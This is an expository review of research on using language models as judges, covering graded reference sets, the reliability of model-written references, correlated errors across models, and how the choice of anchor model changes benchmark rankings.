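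With ChatGPT, the stronger of the two judges, the advantage nearly disappears. On ANTIQUE, LINKAGE led pairwise judging by only 0.005, and when Yang and colleagues drew the reference lists at random three times, pairwise judging averaged higher, at 0.343 against 0.334 for LINKAGE. On TREC-DL-NF, LINKAGE had the highest average over three draws, but only because pointwise judging with the graded list did very badly in one of them. In the other two, pointwise judging did better than LINKAGE. So the list was useful to ChatGPT on TREC-DL-NF, but it's unclear that ranking was the best way to use it.

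On WebGLM, LINKAGE with Mistral identified the best of three answers for 76% of the questions, compared with 54% for pairwise judging. It identified both the best and the worst for only 34%, compared with 44% for BLEU and 38% for BERTScore. The gap between LINKAGE and BLEU is five of the 50 questions, so it could be chance. Still, a method that uses bad references should be good at recognising bad answers, and this result doesn't show that LINKAGE is.

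Lists written by models did about as well as lists of human-graded answers. With ChatGPT on ANTIQUE, the correlation was 0.354 using human-graded answers, 0.335 using a model's list written from one gold answer, and 0.404 using a model's list written without one. This may be because the models deliberately wrote answers with large gaps in quality, while neighbouring grades in ANTIQUE can be hard to tell apart.

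A published example shows how ranks and pairwise verdicts can conflict. One candidate answer to "What is wifi vs bluetooth?" explains how to switch both on for an Apple Watch, and people scored it 0 out of 3. Another explains how to share a phone's internet connection over Bluetooth, and people scored it 2. In pairwise judging, both lost to the best three references and beat the worst, which implies fourth place for both. LINKAGE ranked the Apple Watch answer fifth and the phone answer first. That is the right order, but first place is too high for an answer that never compares the two technologies.

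### List length and the mix of grades

Yang and colleagues also varied the list, using Mistral as the judge and the same candidates for each list. These are the Spearman correlations with three demonstrations in the prompt:

| Grades in the list | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL-NF |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.297 | 0.348 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.348 | 0.342 |
| 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.272 | 0.363 |
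| 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.297 | 0.344 |

An even mix of grades did not always work best, although the paper concludes that it does. The even list of eight did best on TREC-DL-NF but worst on ANTIQUE, where a list with mostly very good and very bad answers was clearly ahead. List length also had no consistent effect on either dataset, although the paper concludes that longer lists help on ANTIQUE, whose web answers are noisy, and hurt on TREC-DL-NF. One of the three longer lists did worse than the short one on ANTIQUE, and one did better on TREC-DL-NF.

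The even list of eight had a correlation of 0.420 in the main ANTIQUE test and only 0.272 here. Something other than the mix of grades must have changed between the two tests, and it affected the correlation more than any change to the list did. Evaluators can't derive a recommended list length or mix of grades from these results.

### A retest with a stronger judge

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MinosEval*, retested LINKAGE with GPT-4 as the judge and proposed a different way to use graded examples. Their method, also called MinosEval, first has GPT-4o decide whether a question asks for facts. If it does, a model extracts the key points from the reference answer, and a second model checks whether each candidate supports or contradicts them. For other questions, a model writes five example answers, labelled excellent, good, fair, poor and bad. The judge reads these to see what quality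 means for that question, then ranks all the candidates together without including the examples in the ranking.

These are the Spearman correlations with human rankings. "Plain listwise" means ranking all the candidates together without the five examples.

| Method | AlignBench | GaokaoBench | ANTIQUE | TREC-DL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.414 | 0.386 | 0.560 | 0.603 |
| Pairwise | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.689 | 0.699 |
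| Plain listwise | 0.515 | 0.647 | 0.686 | 0.730 |
| LINKAGE | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.577 | 0.723 |
| MinosEval | 0.549 | 0.658 | 0.688 | 0.696 |

LINKAGE did worse than plain listwise ranking on all four datasets, though only slightly on TREC-DL-NF. The comparison puts LINKAGE at a disadvantage because the human rankings allow no ties. LINKAGE places each candidate separately, and a list of four references has only five places. If there are six candidates, at least two must tie, and the evaluator has to separate them in some other way. Plain listwise ranking avoids this by comparing the candidates directly.

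But direct comparison needs all the candidates at once and produces only a ranking, which doesn't show whether the top candidate is good or just the best of a bad group. With a stored list of graded responses, an evaluator can score one candidate today and another next month on the same scale.

The overall MinosEval results mix its two methods, so the clearest evidence about graded examples comes from the ANTIQUE questions that don't ask for facts. On those questions, MinosEval had a correlation of 0.759, compared with 0.685 for plain listwise ranking and 0.683 for pairwise judging. Each question had only two to four candidates, so swapping two of them in the ranking could change that question's result a lot. But Fan, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on five samples, and the differences between samples were much smaller than the gain.

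References don't help every judge rank. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, had judges rank long scientific surveys with and without reference material. On structure, the reference raised Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 71% to 82% and lowered GPT-5.2's from 42% to 31%. On content, Qwen3-Max gained one point and GPT-5.2 lost ten. Accuracy is the share of pairs placed in the human order, and a tie counts as wrong unless people also called it a tie, which may explain how GPT-5.2 scored below 50%. The references weren't graded sets, but the result is a reason to test a judge with the graded set before relying on its judgments.

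### Graded responses as examples of the scale

A judge can also read graded responses and then score only the candidate. Reading a response graded 4 might lead the judge to give lower scores, since most responses look good in isolation. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges without references often gave preferred responses more than 8 out of 10 and rejected ones only slightly less.

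Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested a small version of this by showing the judge one scored response to a different prompt. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of 1,753 prompts and was counted correct if the best one got the highest score outright. Its accuracy was 71.7% without an example, 72.4% with a good example, and 73.8% with a bad one. The difference between the good and bad examples is within the margin of error. Averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy to 81.5%, and adding the bad example raised it only to 81.7%. The example seems to have made the judge's scores more consistent, which averaging does better. Examples that answer the same prompt might help more because they also show what a good answer contains, but Lail and Markham didn't test them.

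Examples can also make scores look more accurate without helping the judge tell good from bad. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked physics essays with or without graded sample essays. The samples brought the models' marks much closer to the human marks, but no model's rank correlation with the human marks was clearly above zero in any condition. A judge could get this result by learning that most essays get a middling mark and giving nearly every essay one. An evaluator should therefore check whether the scores rank the essays as humans do, as well as how far they are from human grades on average. The human marks were noisy, which limits how well any judge could do.

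### Benchmarks with several graded responses per prompt

Some recent benchmarks already contain most of what a graded reference set needs, although the data was collected for other reasons. For MinosEval, Fan, Wang and colleagues generated responses from six models to each of 1,088 Chinese questions, and annotators ranked them. They wanted more responses per question than earlier datasets had, because with only two to four, a single mistake has a large effect on the measured agreement. GPT-4o ranked the responses alongside three human annotators, who then changed 98% of its rankings. These corrections matter more because GPT-4o had also written one of the six responses to each question. The annotators recorded an order rather than grades, so readers can't tell from the data whether the top-ranked response to a question was any good.

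Chen and colleagues had experts grade 640 reports, which four models wrote on 40 research tasks using four styles of prompt. The existing public set had only 200 human-graded reports, all in Chinese and stored as plain text without their tables or figures. Each of the new tasks has 16 graded reports, more than enough for a reference list, but Chen and colleagues use them to test judges and don't score new reports against them. The grading cost about $2,260, or $3.50 a report. A typical report is about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the experts can't have spent long on each one unless they were paid very little.

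*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark that comes closest to using good and bad references together. It adapts Japan's 2022 national tests for 14- and 15-year-olds for use with models, and takes its references from the pupils. Its records include the condition for a correct answer, the share of about 900,000 pupils who gave each type of answer, and, where the official reports supply them, sample correct and incorrect answers. The stated purpose of the samples is to capture the variety of valid and invalid reasoning. Two of the researchers consulted all this information when they marked the models' open answers.

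One question asks pupils to show that two even numbers with a difference of 4 always add up to a multiple of 4. A correct sample simplifies the sum to $4(n+1)$. An incorrect one writes

$$2n + (2n + 4) = 2n + 6n = 8n.$$

The algebra is wrong, but $8n$ is also a multiple of 4, so a hurried marker could accept the conclusion. The marker can learn to look for this mistake from the incorrect sample, but not from a gold answer, which shows only correct working.

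The two markers agreed on 70% to 100% of each model's science and mathematics answers. There are only 24 open questions in total, four of them in Japanese, and Takami and colleagues call the results preliminary. No one marked the answers without the samples, so the agreement can't be attributed to the samples.

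## Whether model-written references can be trusted

In the Japanese benchmark, pupils wrote the sample answers and official reports identified the correct ones. Most graded reference sets would come from language models instead, which raises a serious objection. If one model writes the references, another grades them and a third judges the candidate, nothing outside the models confirms the score, and a high score might only mean that the models rate the candidate well.

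An accounting question shows what can go wrong. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for two years. She pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. What is her lease expense for 2023? The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of it fall in 2023, so the answer is $7,875. A tempting wrong answer is $3,000, the amount she actually paid that year. Three things could then distort the score:

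- *Wrong references.* The reference gives $3,000, so the judge rejects a candidate that correctly gives $7,875.
- *Shared errors.* Several models give $3,000. Their agreement looks like confirmation, and the judge makes the same mistake and notices nothing.
- *Self-preference.* Two candidates both give $7,875, and the judge scores one higher because it reads like the judge's own writing.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

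In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used this question and 199 others to test how well judges recognise correct answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 of the questions and their answers, spending about an hour on each. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which GPT-4 had written the published references. The researchers found and corrected 15 of those 40 references that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

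Six models answered all 200 questions, which produced 1,200 responses. Three annotators, who could see the human-written answers, marked each response. They could look things up but couldn't use a chatbot. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each was given either no reference, its own answer to the question, or the human-written answer. The annotators had also marked the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. The table shows each judge's kappa with the annotators when it picked the correct response from a pair.

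| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
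| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a human reference, the judges were reliable mainly on questions they could answer themselves. On questions they couldn't answer, using their own answers as references usually made their verdicts worse. A human reference removed most of the difference in reliability between the two groups of questions.

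A correct reference could matter more than the choice of judge. When the judges marked one response at a time, the small Qwen model with human references had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.56 on the rest. GPT-4o with its own references had a kappa of 0.52 on questions it had answered correctly, but only 0.13 on the rest. These figures aren't exactly comparable because the two judges got different questions wrong. However, Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen could do better than GPT-4o on the same responses when only Qwen had the human references.

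These judges are old, and current models could answer many more of the questions. But developers also test current models on harder questions, so the same problem probably occurs there.

### Checked references and wrong references

The human references might have helped because they were correct or because people wrote them. To find out, the researchers took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its approved answers as references. They also tried an answer to an unrelated question, and a version of the human answer that people had edited to make it wrong. These are the kappas across all five judges:

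| Reference | Kappa with annotators |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

The checked GPT-4o references provided about two-thirds of the improvement that the human ones did, and their margins of error overlap. The human references may also have had a slight advantage because the annotators had read them before marking. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that evaluators can check model-written references instead of writing their own. This helps with graded sets, but only when a model has produced a correct answer for someone to approve.

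An unchecked reference is riskier because judges did much worse with a wrong reference than with none. Wrong references mostly led judges to reject correct responses, though in some cases a judge noticed the mistake and accepted the correct response anyway.

### Where model-written references helped

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports more favourable results. It used 1,385 comparisons from five datasets, most of which test how well a response follows an instruction. GPT-4o wrote the references, and eleven weaker models acted as judges. Their average accuracy was 79.1% with the references and 73.7% without them.

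Weaker judges tended to gain more from references. Mistral-Nemo improved from 63.7% to 73.2%, while Llama-3.1-70B, the most accurate of the eleven, went only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with references.

Much of the gain depended on the instructions. An older prompt that gave little guidance on using the reference reached only 74.0% with GPT-4o's reference and 73.3% with the judge's own. The new prompt tells the judge to check facts against the reference and compare how closely each response matches it. It also discourages content beyond the reference. That makes sense when extra content is usually padding, but on an open-ended task it could penalise a good idea that the reference lacks, such as using tracking dogs in a manhunt.

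GPT-4o gained almost nothing from its own references. Its accuracy was 87.6% with them and 86.8% without.

Better references seemed to help strong judges. An expert edited 23 of GPT-4o's references for a dataset of 319 comparisons in which the worse response is designed to look appealing. The expert didn't see the responses or the human verdicts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% with its own references to 88.4% with the edited ones, and GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%.

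GPT-4o's gain is only about five comparisons. The researchers also chose the 23 references from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any changed verdict would have counted as an improvement. A different reference might have fixed some of these cases even if it was no better.

The study also tested several references at once, on four of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One reference | 78.2% |
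| Three references in one prompt, judged by overall similarity | 76.2% |
| Three references in one prompt, judged by the best match | 74.8% |
| Separate judgments with different references, then a majority vote | 78.9% |

Putting three references in one prompt lowered accuracy. Part of the drop may come from asking about similarity, because a prompt that did so with only one reference scored 77.0%. The three references were also ungraded and all meant to be good, so the results don't show how a judge would use a graded list. They are still a reason not to assume that more references make a better prompt.

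### Why the two studies are compatible

GPT-4o's small average gain from its own references could hide a larger gain on some prompts and a loss on others. Krumdick and colleagues found this pattern when GPT-4o compared pairs. Its own references raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on the roughly 70% of questions it had answered correctly and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the rest. Weighting the two groups 70 to 30 gives an overall kappa of about 0.64 without references and 0.65 with its own, though these figures are approximate because kappas don't average exactly.

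GPT-4o's references could give the weaker judges information they lacked. A judge that writes its own reference gains no new information, although writing it may help the judge organise what it already has.

The tasks also differed in how hard they were for GPT-4o, which could presumably write a good response to most of the instructions but answered only 68% of the finance questions correctly. Neither study used graded sets, but the finance results are the better guide to prompts that exceed the annotators' expertise, and the instruction-following task is closer to open prompts.

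When developers evaluate the strongest available model, no stronger model exists to write the references. The favourable arrangement, in which a strong model helps weaker judges, therefore can't simply be scaled up.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge that ignores a wrong reference can still grade correctly, but the same tendency can lead it to ignore a correct reference. In the swapped-reference tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o should have accepted every candidate that matched the reference it was given. On science questions, it accepted only 14.0% of these candidates when the substituted answer was random and 60.5% when it was plausible. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% and 99.8%, respectively.

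Clearer instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. On the science questions with random swaps, telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the loss.

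In the most important test for model-written references, the researchers took questions on which a judge's answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. A judge that calculates Abigail's expense as $3,000 may therefore fail to follow a reference of $7,875 but follow one of $3,000 without difficulty. The judge's knowledge protects the score only from reference errors that the judge doesn't also make. However, not every answer in this test was clearly wrong. One used "secularism" instead of "separationism" as the word for separating church and state.

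Judges also followed swapped references more often on questions about fast-changing facts, perhaps because their beliefs about those facts were weaker. That would be useful for live prompts. But the study used short factual questions, so it doesn't show how often a judge would reject the grade on a long piece of advice.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even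 when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People would also choose $3,000 more often than an arbitrary amount. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. This makes it easier to tell whether two models are unusually alike. For a reference set, though, a shared mistake does the same harm whether it comes from similar training or a tempting wrong answer.

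More recent results suggest that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap mainly to shared errors, though weak models may also have outvoted better ones.

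*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar behaviour in forecasts on 568 questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on different questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, most sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction.

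As with experts' wrong gold answers, candidates that repeat the reference writer's mistakes benefit, and shared errors can even raise a weak candidate's score above its true accuracy. Suppose a model writes the references for 100 questions and gets 80 right. The results for two candidates might look like this, if two wrong answers match about 60% of the time:

| | Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate |
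|---|---|---|
| Right where the reference is right | 55 | 78 |
| Right where the reference is wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer as the reference | 9 | 5 |
| True number correct | 60 | 90 |
| Score against the references | 64 | 83 |

The weaker candidate gains four points by sharing the reference writer's mistakes, while the stronger one loses seven because it gets no credit for being right where the reference writer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used real models' answers as the answer key. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that wrote it, especially that model's relatives, and underrated more accurate ones.

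### What agreement among three models proves

Suppose three models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and their wrong choices random, the chance that an answer is right when all three agree on it is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3/9} = \frac{0.343}{0.346} \approx 99\%.$$

The division by 9 is there because two further models must choose the same one of three wrong options as the first.

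Now suppose that all three models share a misconception on a fraction $t$ of the questions and give the same wrong answer. On the remaining questions their errors are independent, with an accuracy of $a = 0.7/(1-t)$, so that each model is still right 70% of the time overall. The chance that an agreed answer is right becomes

$$\frac{(1-t)\,a^3}{(1-t)\left[a^3 + (1-a)^3/9\right] + t}.$$

| Share of questions with a shared misconception | Two wrong models choose the same option | All three models agree | Agreed answer is right |
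|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 35% | 99% |
| 5% | 62% | 43% | 88% |
| 13% | 86% | 58% | 78% |

The 62% in the middle row is close to the average that Kim and colleagues measured on four-option questions, and the 86% in the last row is close to the figure for Colombian law. At that level, agreement among three models raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to only 78%. The models also agree more often as their shared errors increase, so a set of references can look more reliable even as it gets worse.

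These numbers depend on how the errors arise. If the models failed on unrelated questions but tended to choose the same wrong option when they failed, a match rate of 60% would still leave an agreed answer right about 97% of the time. The match rate alone can't distinguish these cases. An evaluator would also need to know how often the models fail on the same questions, which requires some human-checked answers.

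Disagreement is easier to interpret. If a question has one correct answer and three models give three different ones, at least two are wrong.

Agreement means less on open prompts, where several different responses can be good. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. Four models asked for a note to the neighbour might therefore write nearly the same note, leaving a judge little to compare with a candidate that took another approach.

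### Three stored references in XDomainBench

*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models write both the questions and the references. It contains 8,598 conversations, each combining questions from one to four of 20 subjects. Three models answer every question, and the researchers delete questions on which the answers differ widely. For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of three decides the gold answer. For other questions, the benchmark stores three generated answers as references, to reduce the noise from relying on one. These references are ungraded, and all three are presumed correct.

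Deleting questions on which the three models disagree removes many errors that only one model makes, but it keeps errors that all three share. In the hypothetical case with shared misconceptions on 13% of questions, this filter would keep 58% of the questions, and 22% of their references would be wrong. The filter would also remove many difficult or open questions, where a graded set would be most useful.

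The real error rate may be much lower. Six doctoral students inspected half of the data and found problems in 0.4% of it, and the researchers used the findings to screen the other half. The inspection was supposed to check whether the references were valid. However, the published checklist covers format, ambiguity, hidden dependencies, leaked text and the plausibility of the conversation's pattern, with no separate item for whether the answer is correct.

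The amount of work also makes a thorough check of every answer unlikely. Half of the benchmark is about 26,000 questions, or 4,400 per student if the work was split equally. At two minutes a question, each student would have needed nearly 150 hours. That is feasible, but two minutes is little time to verify an answer that combines chemistry, finance and law.

Gong and colleagues mainly find that models do worse when a conversation combines more subjects. Average word recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate answer, falls from 31.3% with one subject to 21.9% with four. A judge's scores fall similarly, from 37.1% to 26.8%, so wording alone doesn't explain the decline. But the references may also get worse as the questions become harder. If the judge relied on the same references, both scores could fall even if the candidate answers were just as accurate.

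Some of the scores may also reflect answer length. On single-subject questions with definite answers, Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, had a word recall of 56.4%, compared with 30.8% for GPT-5.2. On F1, which also penalises extra words, the two were almost level at 22.4% and 22.0%. Gong and colleagues attribute the strong results of Mixtral and a similar model to their design, but Mixtral may simply have written longer answers, and having three references doesn't correct for that.

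### A judge's preference for its own text

In the tests by Krumdick and colleagues, judges more often accepted a wrong response if they had written it themselves. This happened on average with every type of reference. The difference was especially large when a judge had no reference or used its own, and smaller with a human reference. The researchers warn that a model's own references can increase this bias even if people have checked them.

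Shared errors can produce this bias even without a preference for familiar prose. Kim and colleagues used one model's multiple-choice answers to mark other models, which left no prose to prefer, and models from the same company still got inflated scores. A judge that wrongly calculates the expense as $3,000 will accept $3,000 as the answer however it is written.

The two causes, shared errors and style, need different remedies. A correct reference can expose a shared error, which probably explains part of the improvement with human references, but it helps less with style. A judge from another company may help with style but protects less against shared errors, because accurate models from different companies make many of the same errors.

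Style probably matters more when the references are graded responses than when they are short factual answers. If one model wrote all the references with high grades, a judge that scores answers by their similarity to the references could reward related models for their phrasing. Evaluators can reduce this risk by including responses from several models at each grade.

None of these precautions measures how much bias is left. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, using answers known to be correct. For open prompts, an evaluator would have to use human ratings instead.

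### Whether human grades restore an outside check

Supporters of graded sets can reply that it doesn't matter who writes the responses as long as people grade them. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* show how much a human grader could add. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A lawyer who recognised the correct answers could recover much of that difference, which the paper argues no automatic way of combining the answers can do. However, the 98.4% overstates how often the models supply a good reference, because some of the 15 will choose the right option by luck.

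Human grades help less when every response is wrong. Suppose four models answer the question about Abigail's lease, and an accountant grades them:

| Response | Reasoning | Grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Counts only what she paid in 2023 | 2 |
| $3,000 | The same | 2 |
| $12,000 | Adds the first two payments | 1 |
| $21,000 | Gives the cost of the whole lease | 1 |

One candidate then answers $7,875 and another answers $10,500, which is the expense for a full year. The grades are accurate, but they don't show which candidate is right, as a correct reference would. The judge has to work that out itself, and the judges in *No Free Labels* were least reliable on the questions they couldn't answer.

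The same difficulty can arise when the set contains good responses. Suppose a candidate's medical advice includes a dangerous dose that none of the references mentions. The judge can learn from the human grades what good advice looks like, but because the graders never saw this candidate, it must rely on its own knowledge to recognize that the dose is wrong.

The judge also has to follow the grades it is given. GPT-4o often rejected answers that matched the reference it was supposed to follow, and a judge could just as easily ignore a low grade on an answer it would otherwise mark correct. GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges would follow the grades more closely, but an evaluator should still test the judge on responses whose human grades contradict the ones it would give on its own.

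Finally, the grades are an outside check only if the graders reach them independently. It is already uncertain whether people can grade answers they couldn't write, and graders could accept a shared mistake because several responses agree on it. Reading the responses together helps graders notice omissions, but it also exposes them to this risk. They could work out the main points of an answer before reading any responses, although that would take up much of the time they save by not writing a gold answer.

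A compromise is to have an expert write a reference only when no response earns a high grade. If all the responses in *No Free Labels* had come from GPT-4o, experts would have had to write references for about 30% of the questions. With several models the share would probably be smaller, but because models make some of the same errors, it would fall less than if their errors were independent.

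## How the choice of references changes the result

Even if people have checked every reference and grade, somebody has to decide which responses go into the set. Suppose two new notes to the neighbour are both worse than note A, which asks kindly and names the hour, and both better than the curt note C. If note B is better than one new note and worse than the other, the two get different scores when the set includes B and the same score when it doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested how much rankings change when one graded set replaces another, but researchers have tested how much they change with a different *anchor*, the single model whose responses are compared with those of every candidate.

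### Twenty-two possible anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* reports the largest test. The researchers collected 22 models' responses to 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark with 500 difficult user queries and 250 creative writing requests. Five judges each compared every pair of models on every prompt, for a total of 866,250 comparisons, and the researchers used these to produce an all-pairs ranking for each judge. They then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with one model, the anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

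The table shows six of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The human ranking comes from Chatbot Arena.

| Anchor | Tau with the all-pairs ranking | Tau with the human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.844 | 0.571 | 57.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
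| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Of the 231 pairs that the 22 models form, 5 came out in a different order from the all-pairs ranking when Gemma 3 was the anchor, and 21 did when OpenAI's o3 was. The strongest model in the group, o3 was also the worst anchor for all five judges, by both standards. This matters in practice because evaluators often choose a strong model as the anchor. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already seen signs that strong models make worse anchors in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, where they tried each of 18 models as the fixed opponent. For most of the strong judges, a stronger opponent produced a ranking less like Chatbot Arena's.

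The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly as bad an anchor as o3 when DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, but it had a tau above 0.90 with two of the other judges, perhaps because those judges rated it more highly. In a smaller repeat with 11 models and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, an older benchmark, the worst anchor was Falcon 40B, a 2023 model. Using it reversed the order of 11 of 55 pairs relative to the all-pairs ranking, while the best anchors reversed only one.

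It is also unclear which anchor is best. The all-pairs ranking reflects only the judge's judgments, and DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a tau of 0.495 with the human ranking, barely above the anchors' average of 0.480. Qwen3 235B was a poor anchor when measured by agreement with the all-pairs ranking, but the second best when measured by agreement with the human ranking. Some of the anchors that beat the all-pairs ranking probably did so by luck, since there were 22 of them.

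The researchers conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best raised the tau between the all-pairs and human rankings by 0.18, and switching from the worst anchor to the best raised the tau with the human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. This comparison probably exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 anchors will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges.

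### Informative comparisons

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, no model beat o3. If two models both lose to the anchor, the evaluator learns little about which is better. The researchers therefore call a comparison informative for two models if the judge's verdicts on them differ, and they average this over all model pairs and prompts. The judge could record a tie, a slight win or loss, or a clear win or loss, so two losing models can still get different verdicts. This is why 45% of comparisons with o3 as the anchor were informative, even though it was unbeaten on two-thirds of the prompts.

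With only wins and losses and a consistent judge, there is a simple limit. If a share $p$ of the models beats the anchor on some prompt, the anchor separates a share of the pairs that is close to

$$2p(1-p).$$

The chance that one of two randomly chosen models beats the anchor and the other doesn't is highest, at 50%, when half of all models beat the anchor. It falls to 18% when only one model in ten does.

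Uninformative comparisons increase the number of prompts that an evaluator needs. Suppose model X does better than model Y on 55% of the prompts that separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs 617 informative prompts, and more prompts in total:

| X's share of the informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
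|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few to detect the smallest of these differences, whichever anchor the evaluator picks. At an average rate of informative comparisons, the simpler test needs 1,143 prompts, and a test that also uses the size of each win needs 930. These totals are approximate because the rate varies between pairs of models.

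Adding more prompts doesn't make up for a bad anchor. The average anchor's agreement with the human ranking caught up with that of the all-pairs ranking at around 600 prompts. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far behind at 750.

Detecting a bad anchor takes few prompts. The researchers estimated each anchor's rate from only ten, and with eight or more models the estimates had a correlation above 0.91 with the full results. The rate is better for ruling anchors out than for choosing among the rest, though. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 235B have almost the same rate in the first table, yet their taus with the all-pairs ranking are 0.957 and 0.844.

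### More opponents or more prompts

An evaluator can also use several anchors. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, the tau with the all-pairs ranking averaged 0.92 for one randomly chosen anchor. As the researchers added anchors, the tau rose and the results varied less between random choices. When all 22 models are anchors, the two rankings are the same, so the tau is 1. Adding anchors to an average one can therefore raise the tau by at most 0.08, less than the 0.10 that an evaluator loses by starting with o3.

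Using several opponents also protects against a judge that contradicts itself. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves when they compare three responses in pairs. GPT-4-Turbo did so on 4% of prompts when the models that wrote the responses differed clearly in quality and on 8% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, did so on 21% to 23% of prompts in every condition. These judges are old, but the pattern suggests that contradictions are most common among close competitors, where the ranking is hardest to get right.

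Xu and colleagues then compared 20 models with one another instead of with a single opponent. They converted the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

With ten times as many comparisons, the tau with Chatbot Arena rose only modestly, from 0.821 to 0.863, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 17 to 13 out of 190.

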